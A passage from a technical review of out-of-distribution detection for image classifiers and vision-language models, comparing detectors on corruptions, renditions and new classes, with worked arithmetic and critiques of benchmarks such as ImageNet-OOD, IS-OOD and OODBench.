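Because $r$ is a sum over pixels, TASTE can also show where a picture looks wrong. On images of factory products from MVTec-AD, it separated defective pixels from normal ones with an AUROC of 69.8%, although neither the classifier nor the diffusion model had been trained on these products. The AUROC was 86.8% for textures such as fabric but only 61.2% for objects. Such a map might work well for ink marks and stickers, since it does not average a small mark over the whole picture.

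Although $r$ is guaranteed to average zero, it can be large for a single ordinary photograph. Kozyra and Reinert therefore also propose averaging $r$ over a whole test set.

### One photograph or four hundred

Averaging can turn a poor detector of single altered pictures into a reliable test for a batch. Suppose clean pictures have detection scores that follow a normal distribution, and slight fogging of the lens lowers every score by an average of 0.2 standard deviations without changing the spread. For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, the AUROC for single pictures is

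$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.141) \approx 56\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is barely better than guessing. But the average of 400 independent scores varies much less than a single score, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$ standard deviations. If the clean mean is known, the shift in the average is

$$z = \frac{0.2}{0.05} = 4$$

standard errors. A drop this large would happen by chance about once in 30,000 clean batches. If the clean mean is itself an estimate from 400 pictures, $z$ falls to about 2.8.

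The calculation holds only if the 400 scores are independent and the fogging affects every picture. If the scores come from 40 short bursts of ten nearly identical video frames, the batch holds only about 40 independent pictures, and $z$ is about 1.3. If the fogging affects one picture in ten, the average moves by only 0.02 standard deviations, and reaching $z = 4$ takes about 40,000 pictures.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) became the model for later batch tests on image classifiers. It compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before running a statistical test. The experiments used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with shifts that included noise, rotation and changes in the mix of classes. The best method overall reduced the images with a classifier already trained for its ordinary task.

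The classifier converts each image into a list of softmax probabilities, one per class. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the probabilities in the new batch with those in a clean batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can detect a change in spread even when the mean stays the same. With ten classes there are ten tests, and each could raise a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at no more than 5%, the method raises an alarm only if at least one test has a p-value below 0.5%.

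A batch alarm doesn't identify the altered pictures, and it can go off when no picture has been altered. If a camera trap suddenly records far more cats than dogs, the softmax probabilities shift even though every photograph is sharp. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training another classifier to tell the new batch from the clean one. A person can then see what has changed by looking at the pictures that this classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch.

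DisCoPatch, the detector by Caetano and colleagues that did well on snow and brightness, cuts a single photograph into patches and passes them through its network as a batch. The network uses batch normalization, which rescales features by their mean and variance over the batch, so its output depends on the statistics of the whole set of patches. Its negative training examples are the imperfect images that a generative model produces when it reconstructs photographs or generates new ones, so it needs no list of corruptions. It reached an average AUROC of 95.5% on ImageNet-C.

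The same arithmetic suggests why patches help. If a photograph gave 64 independent patches, each with a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, their average would shift by 1.6 of its own standard deviations, and the AUROC for a single photograph would rise from 56% to about 87%. Patches from one scene resemble each other, so the real gain from averaging is smaller. Averaging would also improve detection much less for a scribble that crosses only a few patches than for fog or noise, which affect them all.

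## Whether detectors notice changed appearance or new classes

Most tests of new-class detection take the known classes from one collection of photographs and the new classes from another. The collections differ in cameras, framing and compression as well as in objects, and a detector can use any of these differences to identify the new images. Suppose the known classes are cats and dogs in clean photographs, and the new class is airplanes in grainy security-camera images. A detector that responds only to grain will reach an AUROC of 100%, but it will accept a clean photograph of an airplane and flag a grainy photograph of a cat.

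*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argued that existing detectors mostly relied on covariate shift, although their designers meant them to find new classes. *COOkeD* (2025) calls a test set "near" if it differs from the training images only in its classes, and "far" if it also looks different, which makes it easier to tell apart from the training images.

If detectors respond to changed appearance rather than to new classes, newer detectors should lose their advantage when the new classes come from the same source as the known ones. Detectors should also give altered pictures of known classes about the same scores as pictures of new classes.

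### New classes from the same source

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to test both predictions. It contains 31,807 photographs of 637 new classes, such as fried eggs and capacitors. They come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. Photographs in both collections were gathered by the same procedure, so differences in source should be small.

Yang and colleagues left everything that WordNet files under "organism" out of ImageNet-OOD, because WordNet's categories for living things are inconsistent ("cattle", for instance, is not listed under "herbivore"). The dataset therefore can't be used to test how well detectors find unseen breeds or species.

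The experiments tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. For comparison, Yang and colleagues used OpenImage-O, which also has hand-picked new classes but takes its photographs from a different collection. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the networks. Maximum cosine compares the direction of the features with that of each class's weights, and ASH-B is another version of ASH.

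| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B outperforms maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points, while ViM outperforms it by 4.3 and maximum logit by 3.3. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit's lead over maximum softmax probability shrinks to 0.7 points, ViM has no lead, and ASH-B is 0.3 points behind. The paper calls 0.7 points the best improvement, but its own results include a 0.9-point gain for maximum cosine.

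The pictures on which the detectors and the softmax score disagree most suggest where the lost gains came from. ViM tends to give low scores to pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B to pictures that contain text. Yang and colleagues found that such pictures differed from ordinary ImageNet photographs more often in OpenImage-O than in their own set. The evidence consists of a dozen pictures per dataset, chosen for being extreme, so it illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

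The comparison has two other weak points. OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD contain different classes, so part of the general drop in AUROC may come from closer classes rather than the shared source. Yang and colleagues also used the settings recommended by the detectors' designers, which may suit some of the 13 networks badly. ReAct trails the softmax score by 16 points here, yet it was clearly ahead on new classes in BROAD with ResNet-50. It is safer to conclude that the gains shrink than that they vanish, because on ResNet-50 alone, ODIN and OpenMax each led the softmax score by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O and still led by 1.2 and 1.0 points on ImageNet-OOD.

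The small gain that maximum logit retains has an odd origin. AUROC against new classes is a weighted average of two figures, one for known-class photographs that the classifier labels correctly and one for those it gets wrong. With the softmax score, correctly labelled photographs outscore new classes in 86.9% of pairs, and wrongly labelled ones do so in 54.7%. With maximum logit, the figures are 86.3% and 61.8%. For a classifier that is right 76% of the time, the averages are

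$$0.76 \times 86.9 + 0.24 \times 54.7 \approx 79.2$$

$$0.76 \times 86.3 + 0.24 \times 61.8 \approx 80.4$$

Maximum logit's whole improvement comes from giving higher scores to known-class photographs that the classifier mislabels. This counts as success when the task is to find new classes, because those photographs still belong to known classes. It does not mean that maximum logit better separates new classes from photographs the classifier labels correctly.

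### Renditions at a matched distance

Comparing a change of appearance with a change of class requires some measure of how large each change is. Yang and colleagues took their measure from a ResNet-50 that had learned from PASS, a collection without people in it, using a method (MoCo-v2) that needs no labels. For every picture in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD, they computed the distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image in this network's features. They then sorted each dataset into 100 subsets by distance $d$, measured how well the detectors separated each subset from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and fitted a line for each dataset:

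$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta d$$

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ is 85.0% to 87.4% on the renditions and 75.5% to 77.9% on the new classes. The intervals are also disjoint for ViM and ReAct, but they overlap for the softmax score. At equal distance, the three newer detectors therefore flag drawings of known classes more easily than photographs of new ones.

An intercept is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero, and a gap between two intercepts need not persist at larger distances. For example, the lines $86 + 10d$ and $76 + 30d$ start ten points apart and meet at $d = 0.5$. This objection is weak for energy and ViM, whose fitted lines stay clearly apart over the distances plotted. It is stronger for ReAct, whose lines partly overlap.

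The choice of feature space is a more serious problem. MoCo-v2 is trained to give similar features to cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the same picture, so some changes of appearance have little effect on the distances between its features. A photograph of a new object and a painting could be equally far from ImageNet by this measure, even if the painting disturbs an ordinary classifier much more. Matching on this distance would then pair large changes of appearance with modest changes of class. Measuring the distances again with a differently trained network would show how much of the gap depends on the feature space.

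### The zoomed ostrich and the untrained network

Yang and colleagues also give the example of an ostrich photograph, which a ResNet-50 labeled correctly with nearly 100% confidence. The softmax score, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After they zoomed in on the bird, the model still labeled it correctly with 98% confidence, and the softmax score ranked it above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. That ranking fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. They report falls of 38.4% for ViM and 39.6% for ReAct, but ReAct's ranking can have fallen by at most 38.6 points if it ended at 61.4%.

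The ostrich example shows that a harmless zoom can change these scores substantially without changing the prediction. It is only one photograph, presumably chosen because it shows the effect well, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

Another check used networks with random weights. Yang and colleagues argue that a sound detector should score about 50% on every dataset with such a network, because it has not been trained on any images. They ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s. The detectors flagged blurred photographs from ImageNet-C more often than clean ones, and noisy photographs less often. They also tended to rate renditions as more in-distribution than photographs. They scored near 50% on ImageNet-OOD. Results were broadly similar with untrained DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50 networks.

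The premise is debatable. An untrained network is still a fixed function of the pixels, and almost any function of the pixels gives different values for smooth and grainy pictures. An AUROC away from 50% shows that two collections differ in simple image statistics, as blurred and noisy images clearly do from clean ones. It doesn't show that a trained network's detector relies on the same statistics, and for noise the detector evidently doesn't. Untrained networks scored noisy photographs as more normal than clean ones, whereas the energy score on a trained ResNet-50 detected severe noise almost perfectly in BROAD.

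The check is more useful as evidence about the dataset. Its result, near 50%, means ImageNet-OOD has much the same simple statistics as ImageNet-1K, as its makers intended.

### Renditions are a poor substitute for corruptions

For a direct contest between the two kinds of shift, Yang and colleagues asked detectors to accept altered pictures of known classes and reject ImageNet-OOD. An AUROC below 50% means that the altered pictures look less familiar than the new classes. These are five of the nine detectors, again averaged over 13 networks:

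| Detector | Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum cosine | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

All nine detectors fall below 50% with renditions and sketches, but only four do with corruptions. The other five score new classes as slightly less familiar than corrupted photographs. The claim that detectors respond more to changed appearance than to new classes therefore holds for drawings and paintings, but not generally for noise and blur.

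*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found the same order with a different set of new classes, also from ImageNet-21K and split into an easier and a harder half. The figures are AUROC percentages for separating each set from ordinary ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50.

| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | New classes, easier | New classes, harder |
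|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 64.63 | 80.53 | 80.16 | 75.01 |
| Maximum logit | 67.92 | 86.71 | 80.28 | 75.05 |
| Energy | 68.05 | 87.04 | 79.76 | 74.96 |
| ODIN | 63.69 | 85.62 | 74.56 | 75.27 |

Every score detects renditions best and corruptions worst, with new classes in between. Maximum logit beats softmax by six points on renditions but by almost nothing on new classes, which agrees with the ImageNet-OOD results. The corruption figures are far below BROAD's 91% for energy on ResNet-50, because BROAD used only the strongest setting and Wang and colleagues used corruptions of varying strength. Strong enough corruption would reverse the order, so whether changed appearance is easier to detect than new classes depends on how strong the changes in the test are.

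Differences between a network's layers may explain why renditions and corruptions behave so differently. In the layer-by-layer tests by Karmacharya and colleagues, the last layer was best for ImageNet-R and earlier layers were best for ImageNet-C. The last layer was also best for NINCO, a hand-checked set of new classes, while earlier layers were best for Textures, which researchers usually count as new classes too. A painting of a dog changes the shapes and surfaces that a classifier uses to recognise dogs, much as a new object would. Detectors that use only the last layer are well placed to catch both paintings and new objects, but poorly placed to catch blur.

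Wang and colleagues saw a related pattern in a ResNet-18 that had learned four classes of CIFAR-10. Pictures of the other six classes produced almost the same peak activations as known classes in the early layers and diverged only later. Pictures of house numbers from SVHN, a different source, differed clearly from the known classes in the early layers but grew more similar to them towards the last layers.

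In tests on bird images by Wang and colleagues, the softmax score detected new classes better than new backgrounds. They trained classifiers on some of the 200 classes in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and tested them on the remaining classes. They also used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto other backgrounds. The softmax score detected the new birds with an AUROC of 88.1% on the easier half and 79.4% on the harder half, and known birds on new backgrounds with AUROCs of 81.7% and 75.3%. The lower AUROC for new backgrounds is desirable because the bird itself is unchanged.

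What happens to photographs that the classifier gets right matters more in practice than an average over all altered images. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted the correctly labelled pictures that it threw away:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corruptions | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
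| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

ViM discards correctly labelled corrupted photographs more often than new classes. Corruptions fare worse than renditions in this table, although the earlier comparisons indicated the opposite. The renditions a classifier labels correctly are probably those most like photographs, so leaving out its mistakes removes the drawings least like them.

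### Training on outliers

Training can also change which shift a detector responds to. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. In small tests by Wang and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the softmax score's AUROC, averaged over six datasets from other sources, rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. On ImageNet the benefit mostly disappeared. With pictures of scenes from Places as the outliers, maximum logit gained 2.1 points on the easier new classes and 0.5 on the harder ones, but lost about six points on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. With 15 million web pictures as the outliers, it did worse on all four.

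Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training outliers resemble the test images. Detection improved when the two sets were closer in feature space. On small benchmarks the outliers happened to be similar to the test images, so the near-perfect scores there are weak evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise novelty in general.

Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure improved a ResNet-18's detection of most of their new-class sets but could significantly reduce its classification accuracy on pictures with a changed appearance, including CIFAR-10-C. Their new-class sets include house numbers, handwritten digits and textures, which look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the improvement may come partly from detecting changed appearance.

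### Shifts in small steps

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argued that there is no sharp line between images that are out-of-distribution and images that are not, and built a benchmark called IS-OOD that grades images by how far they have shifted.

The grading relies on CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Long and colleagues trained a matrix that rotates CLIP's features so that one half should describe the content of a picture and the other half its appearance. The training used only text. Take the captions "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". With $d$ for the distance between the content halves of two captions, training lowers

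$$L = d(\text{dog photo}, \text{dog sketch}) - d(\text{dog photo}, \text{cat photo}) + \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. A similar loss trains the appearance half, with the roles of the sketch and the cat exchanged. Because CLIP places matching texts and images close together, the same matrix can split the features of images.

They then measured how far each of about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K pictures lay from ImageNet-1K in content and in appearance, and divided each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 subsets. A second dataset, Syn-IS, covers the same 64 combinations of levels with 5,000 generated pictures per subset, in styles such as stained glass and papercut.

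They measure sensitivity as the slope of AUROC against the shift level. If AUROC rises evenly from 50% at level 1 to 85% at level 8, the slope is 5 points per level. A negative slope means that larger shifts made the images harder to detect. All the detectors ran on a ResNet-50.

| Detector | Real: content | Real: appearance | Generated: content | Generated: appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5.59 | −1.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
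| ODIN | 5.26 | −0.46 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | −1.98 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| Nearest neighbour | 6.64 | −2.18 | 3.30 | 1.71 |
| ASH | 5.56 | −1.73 | 3.52 | 0.75 |
| DICE | 4.52 | −1.29 | 2.96 | −0.13 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | −0.56 | 2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 | −1.03 |

On real photographs, every detector except RankFeat responds more strongly to changes in content than to changes in appearance. More unusual appearance mostly makes new objects harder to detect, perhaps because it interferes with the features that would reveal them. The generated images have far stronger styles, and a more unusual style makes detection easier for five of the eight detectors. On these images, appearance affects the Mahalanobis score slightly more than content does.

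Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on most detectors. Three features of the benchmark limit that conclusion.

Levels of content and levels of appearance are not measured in a common unit. Dividing the same range of appearance into four levels instead of eight would roughly double the slope for appearance. That range is also narrow in ImageNet-21K, whose photographs mostly look like those in ImageNet-1K, as Long and colleagues acknowledge.

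The real pictures are also spread very unevenly across the grid. The subset with the least change in appearance and the most in content has 898, while the subset with the opposite combination has none. The real-photograph results therefore include almost no pictures of known objects in a drastically changed style, which caused the problems in Yang and colleagues' tests. Syn-IS fills these gaps with generated pictures, but these contain artifacts that may make them easier to detect.

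Finally, corruption evidently disturbs CLIP's content half, so a badly blurred dog could receive a high content level even though its class is known. When Long and colleagues classified pictures using only that half, accuracy was 67.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 43.1% on ImageNet-C. The split works much better for style, with 66.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R.

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Yang and colleagues asked whether a detector responds more strongly to a known object in an unfamiliar style than to a new object in a familiar style, and found that it does. Long and colleagues asked what makes it easier for a detector to catch the images it should reject. They found that, among photographs of similar style, images are easier to catch when their objects differ more from the known ones. A detector can respond strongly to new objects and still be unable to tell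 them from drawings of known ones.

### Generated pictures close to the training set

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) generated both kinds of shift using only the training images. Their "near" images are meant to resemble the training set but belong to none of its classes, while their "shifted" images are meant to look different but keep their class.

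To measure whether a picture belongs to a known class, they used several classifiers and computed how much these disagree:

$$\mathrm{MI}(x) = H\big[\bar{p}(y \mid x)\big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[p_t(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the softmax output of classifier $t$, $\bar{p}$ is the average output and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1 and another gives "cat" a probability of 1, the average is evenly split and MI is 0.69. If both give each class a probability of 0.5, MI is 0 because their outputs are identical. For near pictures, the generator had to raise this disagreement while staying visually close to real images, and for shifted pictures it had to do the reverse.

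On all four vision transformers, the softmax score detected the near pictures less well than the new classes in OpenImage-O. For ViT-B/16, AUROC was 75.7% on the near pictures and 90.8% on OpenImage-O, and the gap on the other three models ranged from 8.5 to 11.2 points. But Species, another outside collection, was harder to detect than the near pictures on all four, with an AUROC of 59.8% for ViT-B/16. Yang and colleagues point out that Species overlaps with the known classes (one of its mushrooms belongs to the ImageNet class "agaric"), which could explain part of its low figure. The results are therefore mixed support for the view that a different source makes detection easier. Mukhoti and colleagues also kept only ImageNet pictures with an MI between 0.4 and 0.8, and so partly chose the difficulty themselves. The near pictures show scrambled patches of known classes and no recognisable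 object, so they test whether a detector rejects pictures without a valid label, which is not quite the same as spotting a new class.

Their ResNet-50 figures are hard to reconcile with other work. The softmax score reaches only 58.2% on OpenImage-O, compared with 84.0% in the ImageNet-OOD experiments and 84.85% in BROAD, so the transformer results in the table are safer to rely on.

Mukhoti and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, but did not run detectors on the shifted pictures. For ViT-B/16, the error was 3.6% on ordinary photographs, 11.2% on average for ImageNet-C at its strongest setting, and 26.2% on the shifted pictures, where the network was overconfident. A changed appearance can thus lead a classifier to give wrong answers with high confidence, and these are the errors a softmax detector is least likely to flag.

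### Transformers and vision-language models

All 13 networks in the ImageNet-OOD study were convolutional, and transformers do not always follow the same pattern. In BROAD, the softmax score on a ViT detected new classes better than it detected severe corruptions. Like ImageNet-O, ImageNet-OOD is a doubtful test for many transformers, because their pretraining included the classes it treats as new.

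An unfamiliar image source makes detection much easier for some combinations of network and score, but no easier for others. In 2026, Karmacharya and colleagues tested a ViT and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet-1K, on handwritten digits, which differ from ImageNet in both class and appearance. The energy score detected the digits with an AUROC of 96.8% on the ResNet-50 but only 52.7% on the ViT, where it reached 66.0% on NINCO. On the same ViT, the Mahalanobis score reached 93.8% on digits and 86.4% on NINCO.

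*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tests CLIP-based detectors without differences in source by splitting ImageNet-1K itself. Its ImageNet-X test treats 500 classes as known and 500 as new, with closely related classes on opposite sides, such as Dalmatians (known) and Great Pyrenees (new). The detector MCM, which applies a softmax to the picture's similarity to each class name, scored 90.5% on sets from other sources but 74.3% on ImageNet-X. NegLabel, which also compares the picture with words outside the list of class names, led MCM by 4.3 points on the other sources but trailed it by 2.2 on ImageNet-X. ASH-B similarly lost its advantage on ImageNet-OOD, but the new classes in ImageNet-X are also much closer in meaning to the known ones, so the shared source can't fully explain the results.

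A companion test, ImageNet-FS-X, adds corruptions, renditions and newly collected photographs to both the known and the new classes, so a changed appearance no longer identifies the new ones. The nine detectors' AUROC for telling new classes from known ones dropped by 3.7 to 7.3 points, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90).

Researchers have not agreed on a clean test for detecting new classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines ImageNet-OOD with NINCO and ImageNet-O to test CLIP detectors on semantic shift alone. Yang and colleagues had criticised NINCO for drawing on other sources and ImageNet-O for including "pastry dough", which belongs to the known class "dough".

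Work on detecting changed appearance for its own sake sets a limit from the other side. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, report that standard out-of-distribution detectors are ineffective at this task. Their test sets include small shifts, such as a second collection of ordinary photographs of the ImageNet classes, as well as renditions and corruptions. They point to a bound that applies to any method. With equal numbers of original and shifted images, the lowest possible error rate is

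$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a TV of 0.1, even a perfect detector misjudges 45% of single images. Sensitivity to paintings and sketches is therefore no guide to how a detector will handle slight changes in lighting or a new camera.

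## Whether a detector should reject a damaged image

Whether a detector should reject a blurred photograph of a dog depends on its task, which researchers have defined in three ways. In shift detection, the detector should reject every altered image. In failure detection, it should reject the images that the classifier labels wrongly, whatever the cause. In full-spectrum detection, it should accept altered images of known classes and reject only images of new classes.

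### Six images under three definitions

Suppose a test has two clean images, two corrupted images of known classes and two images of new classes. The classifier correctly labels one clean image and one corrupted image, but it necessarily mislabels both new-class images.

| Image | Label | Score | Shift detection | Failure detection | Full-spectrum detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | 0.9 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
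| Clean | Wrong | 0.4 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Corrupted | Right | 0.8 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 0.3 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| New class | Wrong | 0.5 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| New class | Wrong | 0.35 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In shift detection, the clean image at 0.9 scores higher than all four images to be rejected, and the one at 0.4 outscores two of them. That makes 6 of 8 pairs, so AUROC is 75%. Without the new-class images, it would be 3 of 4 pairs, also 75%. In full-spectrum detection, the images at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore both new-class images, the one at 0.4 outscores one of them, and the one at 0.3 outscores neither. That makes 5 of 8 pairs, so AUROC is 62.5%. In failure detection, the images at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all the others, so AUROC is 100%.

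A second detector reacts mainly to corruption. It scores the clean images 0.9 and 0.8, the new-class images 0.5 and 0.4, and the corrupted images 0.3 and 0.2. The clean and corrupted images are from known classes, and the first score in each of those pairs is for the correctly labelled image. The detector's AUROC is 100% for shift detection, 62.5% for failure detection and 50% for full-spectrum detection. It does better than the first detector at shift detection and worse at the other two tasks.

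### Rejecting every altered image

The argument for shift detection is that a classifier's measured accuracy applies only to images from the same source as its test set. A damaged photograph comes from a different source, so nobody can use that accuracy to judge how far to trust the classifier's label. On this view, the user should know about the damage even if the label is right.

Anthony and colleagues, who ran the ink experiments, add that some artefacts make a prediction unfit for use. This assumes that a diagnosis should be based on the lesion, not just be correct. In the study by Anthony and Kamnitsas, some diagnoses depended on where somebody had laid a ruler. A doctor can't rely on such a diagnosis, and taking another photograph may be easy.

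The drawback of shift detection is that it also rejects images that the classifier labels correctly. Averly and Chao measured this in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, using four collections that show ImageNet classes with a changed appearance. ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs gathered in much the same way as the originals, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. The other two contain sketches and renditions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of images that the network labels correctly, and the second is the percentage that a detector using the maximum softmax probability accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

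| Images | ResNet-50 | CLIP with ResNet-50 | CLIP with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 / 93.9 | 59.5 / 95.4 | 75.8 / 94.6 |
| Sketches | 24.1 / 65.7 | 35.5 / 78.4 | 59.6 / 87.4 |
| Renditions | 36.2 / 71.6 | 60.6 / 92.3 | 87.7 / 96.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 / 81.5 | 22.8 / 89.5 | 70.7 / 91.2 |

ResNet-50 correctly labels 72.4% of the photographs in ImageNet-V2, so a detector that rejected the whole dataset would discard those correct labels. The largest CLIP model correctly labels 87.7% of renditions, and a detector using the softmax score accepts 96.1% of renditions. With a more robust classifier, rejecting every shifted image therefore discards more correct labels and is harder to do using this score.

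Supporters of shift detection have two replies. First, a system can flag an image and still show the user its predicted label. Second, Averly and Chao could calculate how many correct predictions a detector would discard only because somebody had already given the altered images their correct labels. The operator of a new camera has no such labels, so the classifier's accuracy on its damaged images could be 88% or 24%. This second reply is weaker once somebody has checked a sample of those images.

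### Rejecting what the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao propose failure detection instead. Their premise is that a detector exists to stop wrong labels from being used. New-class images always get a wrong label, but altered images of known classes get one only some of the time, so whether to reject them should depend on the result. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the target is

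$$z = \begin{cases} +1 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 \ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

The other two definitions then become special cases of failure detection. It is the same as shift detection if the classifier labels every clean image correctly and every altered image wrongly, and the same as full-spectrum detection if the classifier labels every image of a known class correctly, however altered. Real classifiers fall between these two cases. For ResNet-50, the softmax score accepts 71.6% of renditions, but the classifier labels only 36.2% of all renditions correctly. At least 35.4% of all renditions are therefore accepted with a wrong label, about half of those accepted.

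Averly and Chao compared five post-hoc scores on several ImageNet classifiers: the softmax score, maximum logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly, rather than the usual 95% of all clean images. Clean images that the classifier mislabels tend to score low, so leaving them out raises the threshold. With ResNet-50, the higher threshold reduced the share of new-class images accepted under every score, with the largest reduction for softmax.

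Among the six images, accepting both clean ones requires a threshold of 0.4, which also accepts the new-class image at 0.5. If the detector only has to accept the correctly labelled clean image, the threshold can rise to 0.9, which rejects both new-class images. But this also rejects the corrupted image at 0.8, which the classifier labels correctly, so a threshold based only on clean images can be too strict for altered ones.

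The softmax score was best at catching mistakes on clean photographs with every network, and generally best at separating right from wrong labels on altered images. Accepting correctly labelled altered images while rejecting mislabelled clean ones was harder. No single score was best at detecting new classes with every network. The main experiments did not include noise or blur, and BROAD's error test left out correctly labelled corrupted photographs.

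Averly and Chao also report that more accurate classifiers make it easier to separate right labels from wrong ones on altered images. Part of this comes from their measure, the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted images with correct labels) and recall (the share of correctly labelled images accepted). For a classifier with accuracy $a$, a detector that accepts everything has a precision of $a$ and a recall of 1, so

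$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1 + a}$$

That gives 0.53 for ResNet-50 on renditions and 0.93 for the largest CLIP model, with no detection at all. The reported trend may still be real, but a rise in F1 alone doesn't establish it. The trend had a clear exception on clean photographs, where the measure is the share of mistakes accepted. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, including longer training and softened labels, was more accurate than many other networks, but its mistakes were harder to detect.

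In failure detection, AUROC does not account for how many mistakes a classifier makes. Suppose classifier A labels 60 of 100 images correctly and ranks all of them above its 40 mistakes, for an AUROC of 100%. Classifier B labels 90 correctly but ranks them less well, for an AUROC of 80%. If the user needs answers for 80 images, A will get 20 wrong, while B will get at most 10 wrong. Anyone choosing between classifiers should therefore compare their error rates on accepted images at the same acceptance rate.

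A more serious problem with failure detection is that a classifier can label a damaged image correctly by luck. If damage reduces every image to pure static, a classifier with ten equally common classes will still match the original label about one time in ten. The detector must then accept exactly those images, although nothing in them distinguishes them from the rest. The target also changes whenever engineers retrain the classifier, so the same photograph can go from "reject" to "accept".

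For someone running a particular system, dependence on the classifier is an advantage, because that classifier's mistakes are the ones that cause harm. Lucky guesses are also a manageable problem if the score estimates the probability of a correct label. Static would score about 0.1 and be rejected, though the detector would be counted wrong on the few static images that the classifier happened to label correctly. The ruler cases are harder, because the probability that a diagnosis is right doesn't show whether it depends on the ruler. A stricter target would require the label to be correct with and without the ruler.

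### Failure-based labels for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words, so it has no fixed list of classes, and it is unclear what would count as a new one. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore look for images in which a common object is hard to recognise, for example because it is small and unrelated to the main scene or has an unusual shape. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well everyday photographs and street scenes match the names of the labelled objects in them. An image-name pair counts as out-of-distribution if the match is weak or another name matches better.

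The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no samples. About 18,000 come from pairs that both scoring models flagged, and 22,000 from pairs that only one flagged. Each pair leads to two questions, one asking whether the image contains the object and the other whether it does *not*. A model that always answers "yes" therefore gets 50%. These are the accuracies of four of the ten models, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one | Flagged by both |
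|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
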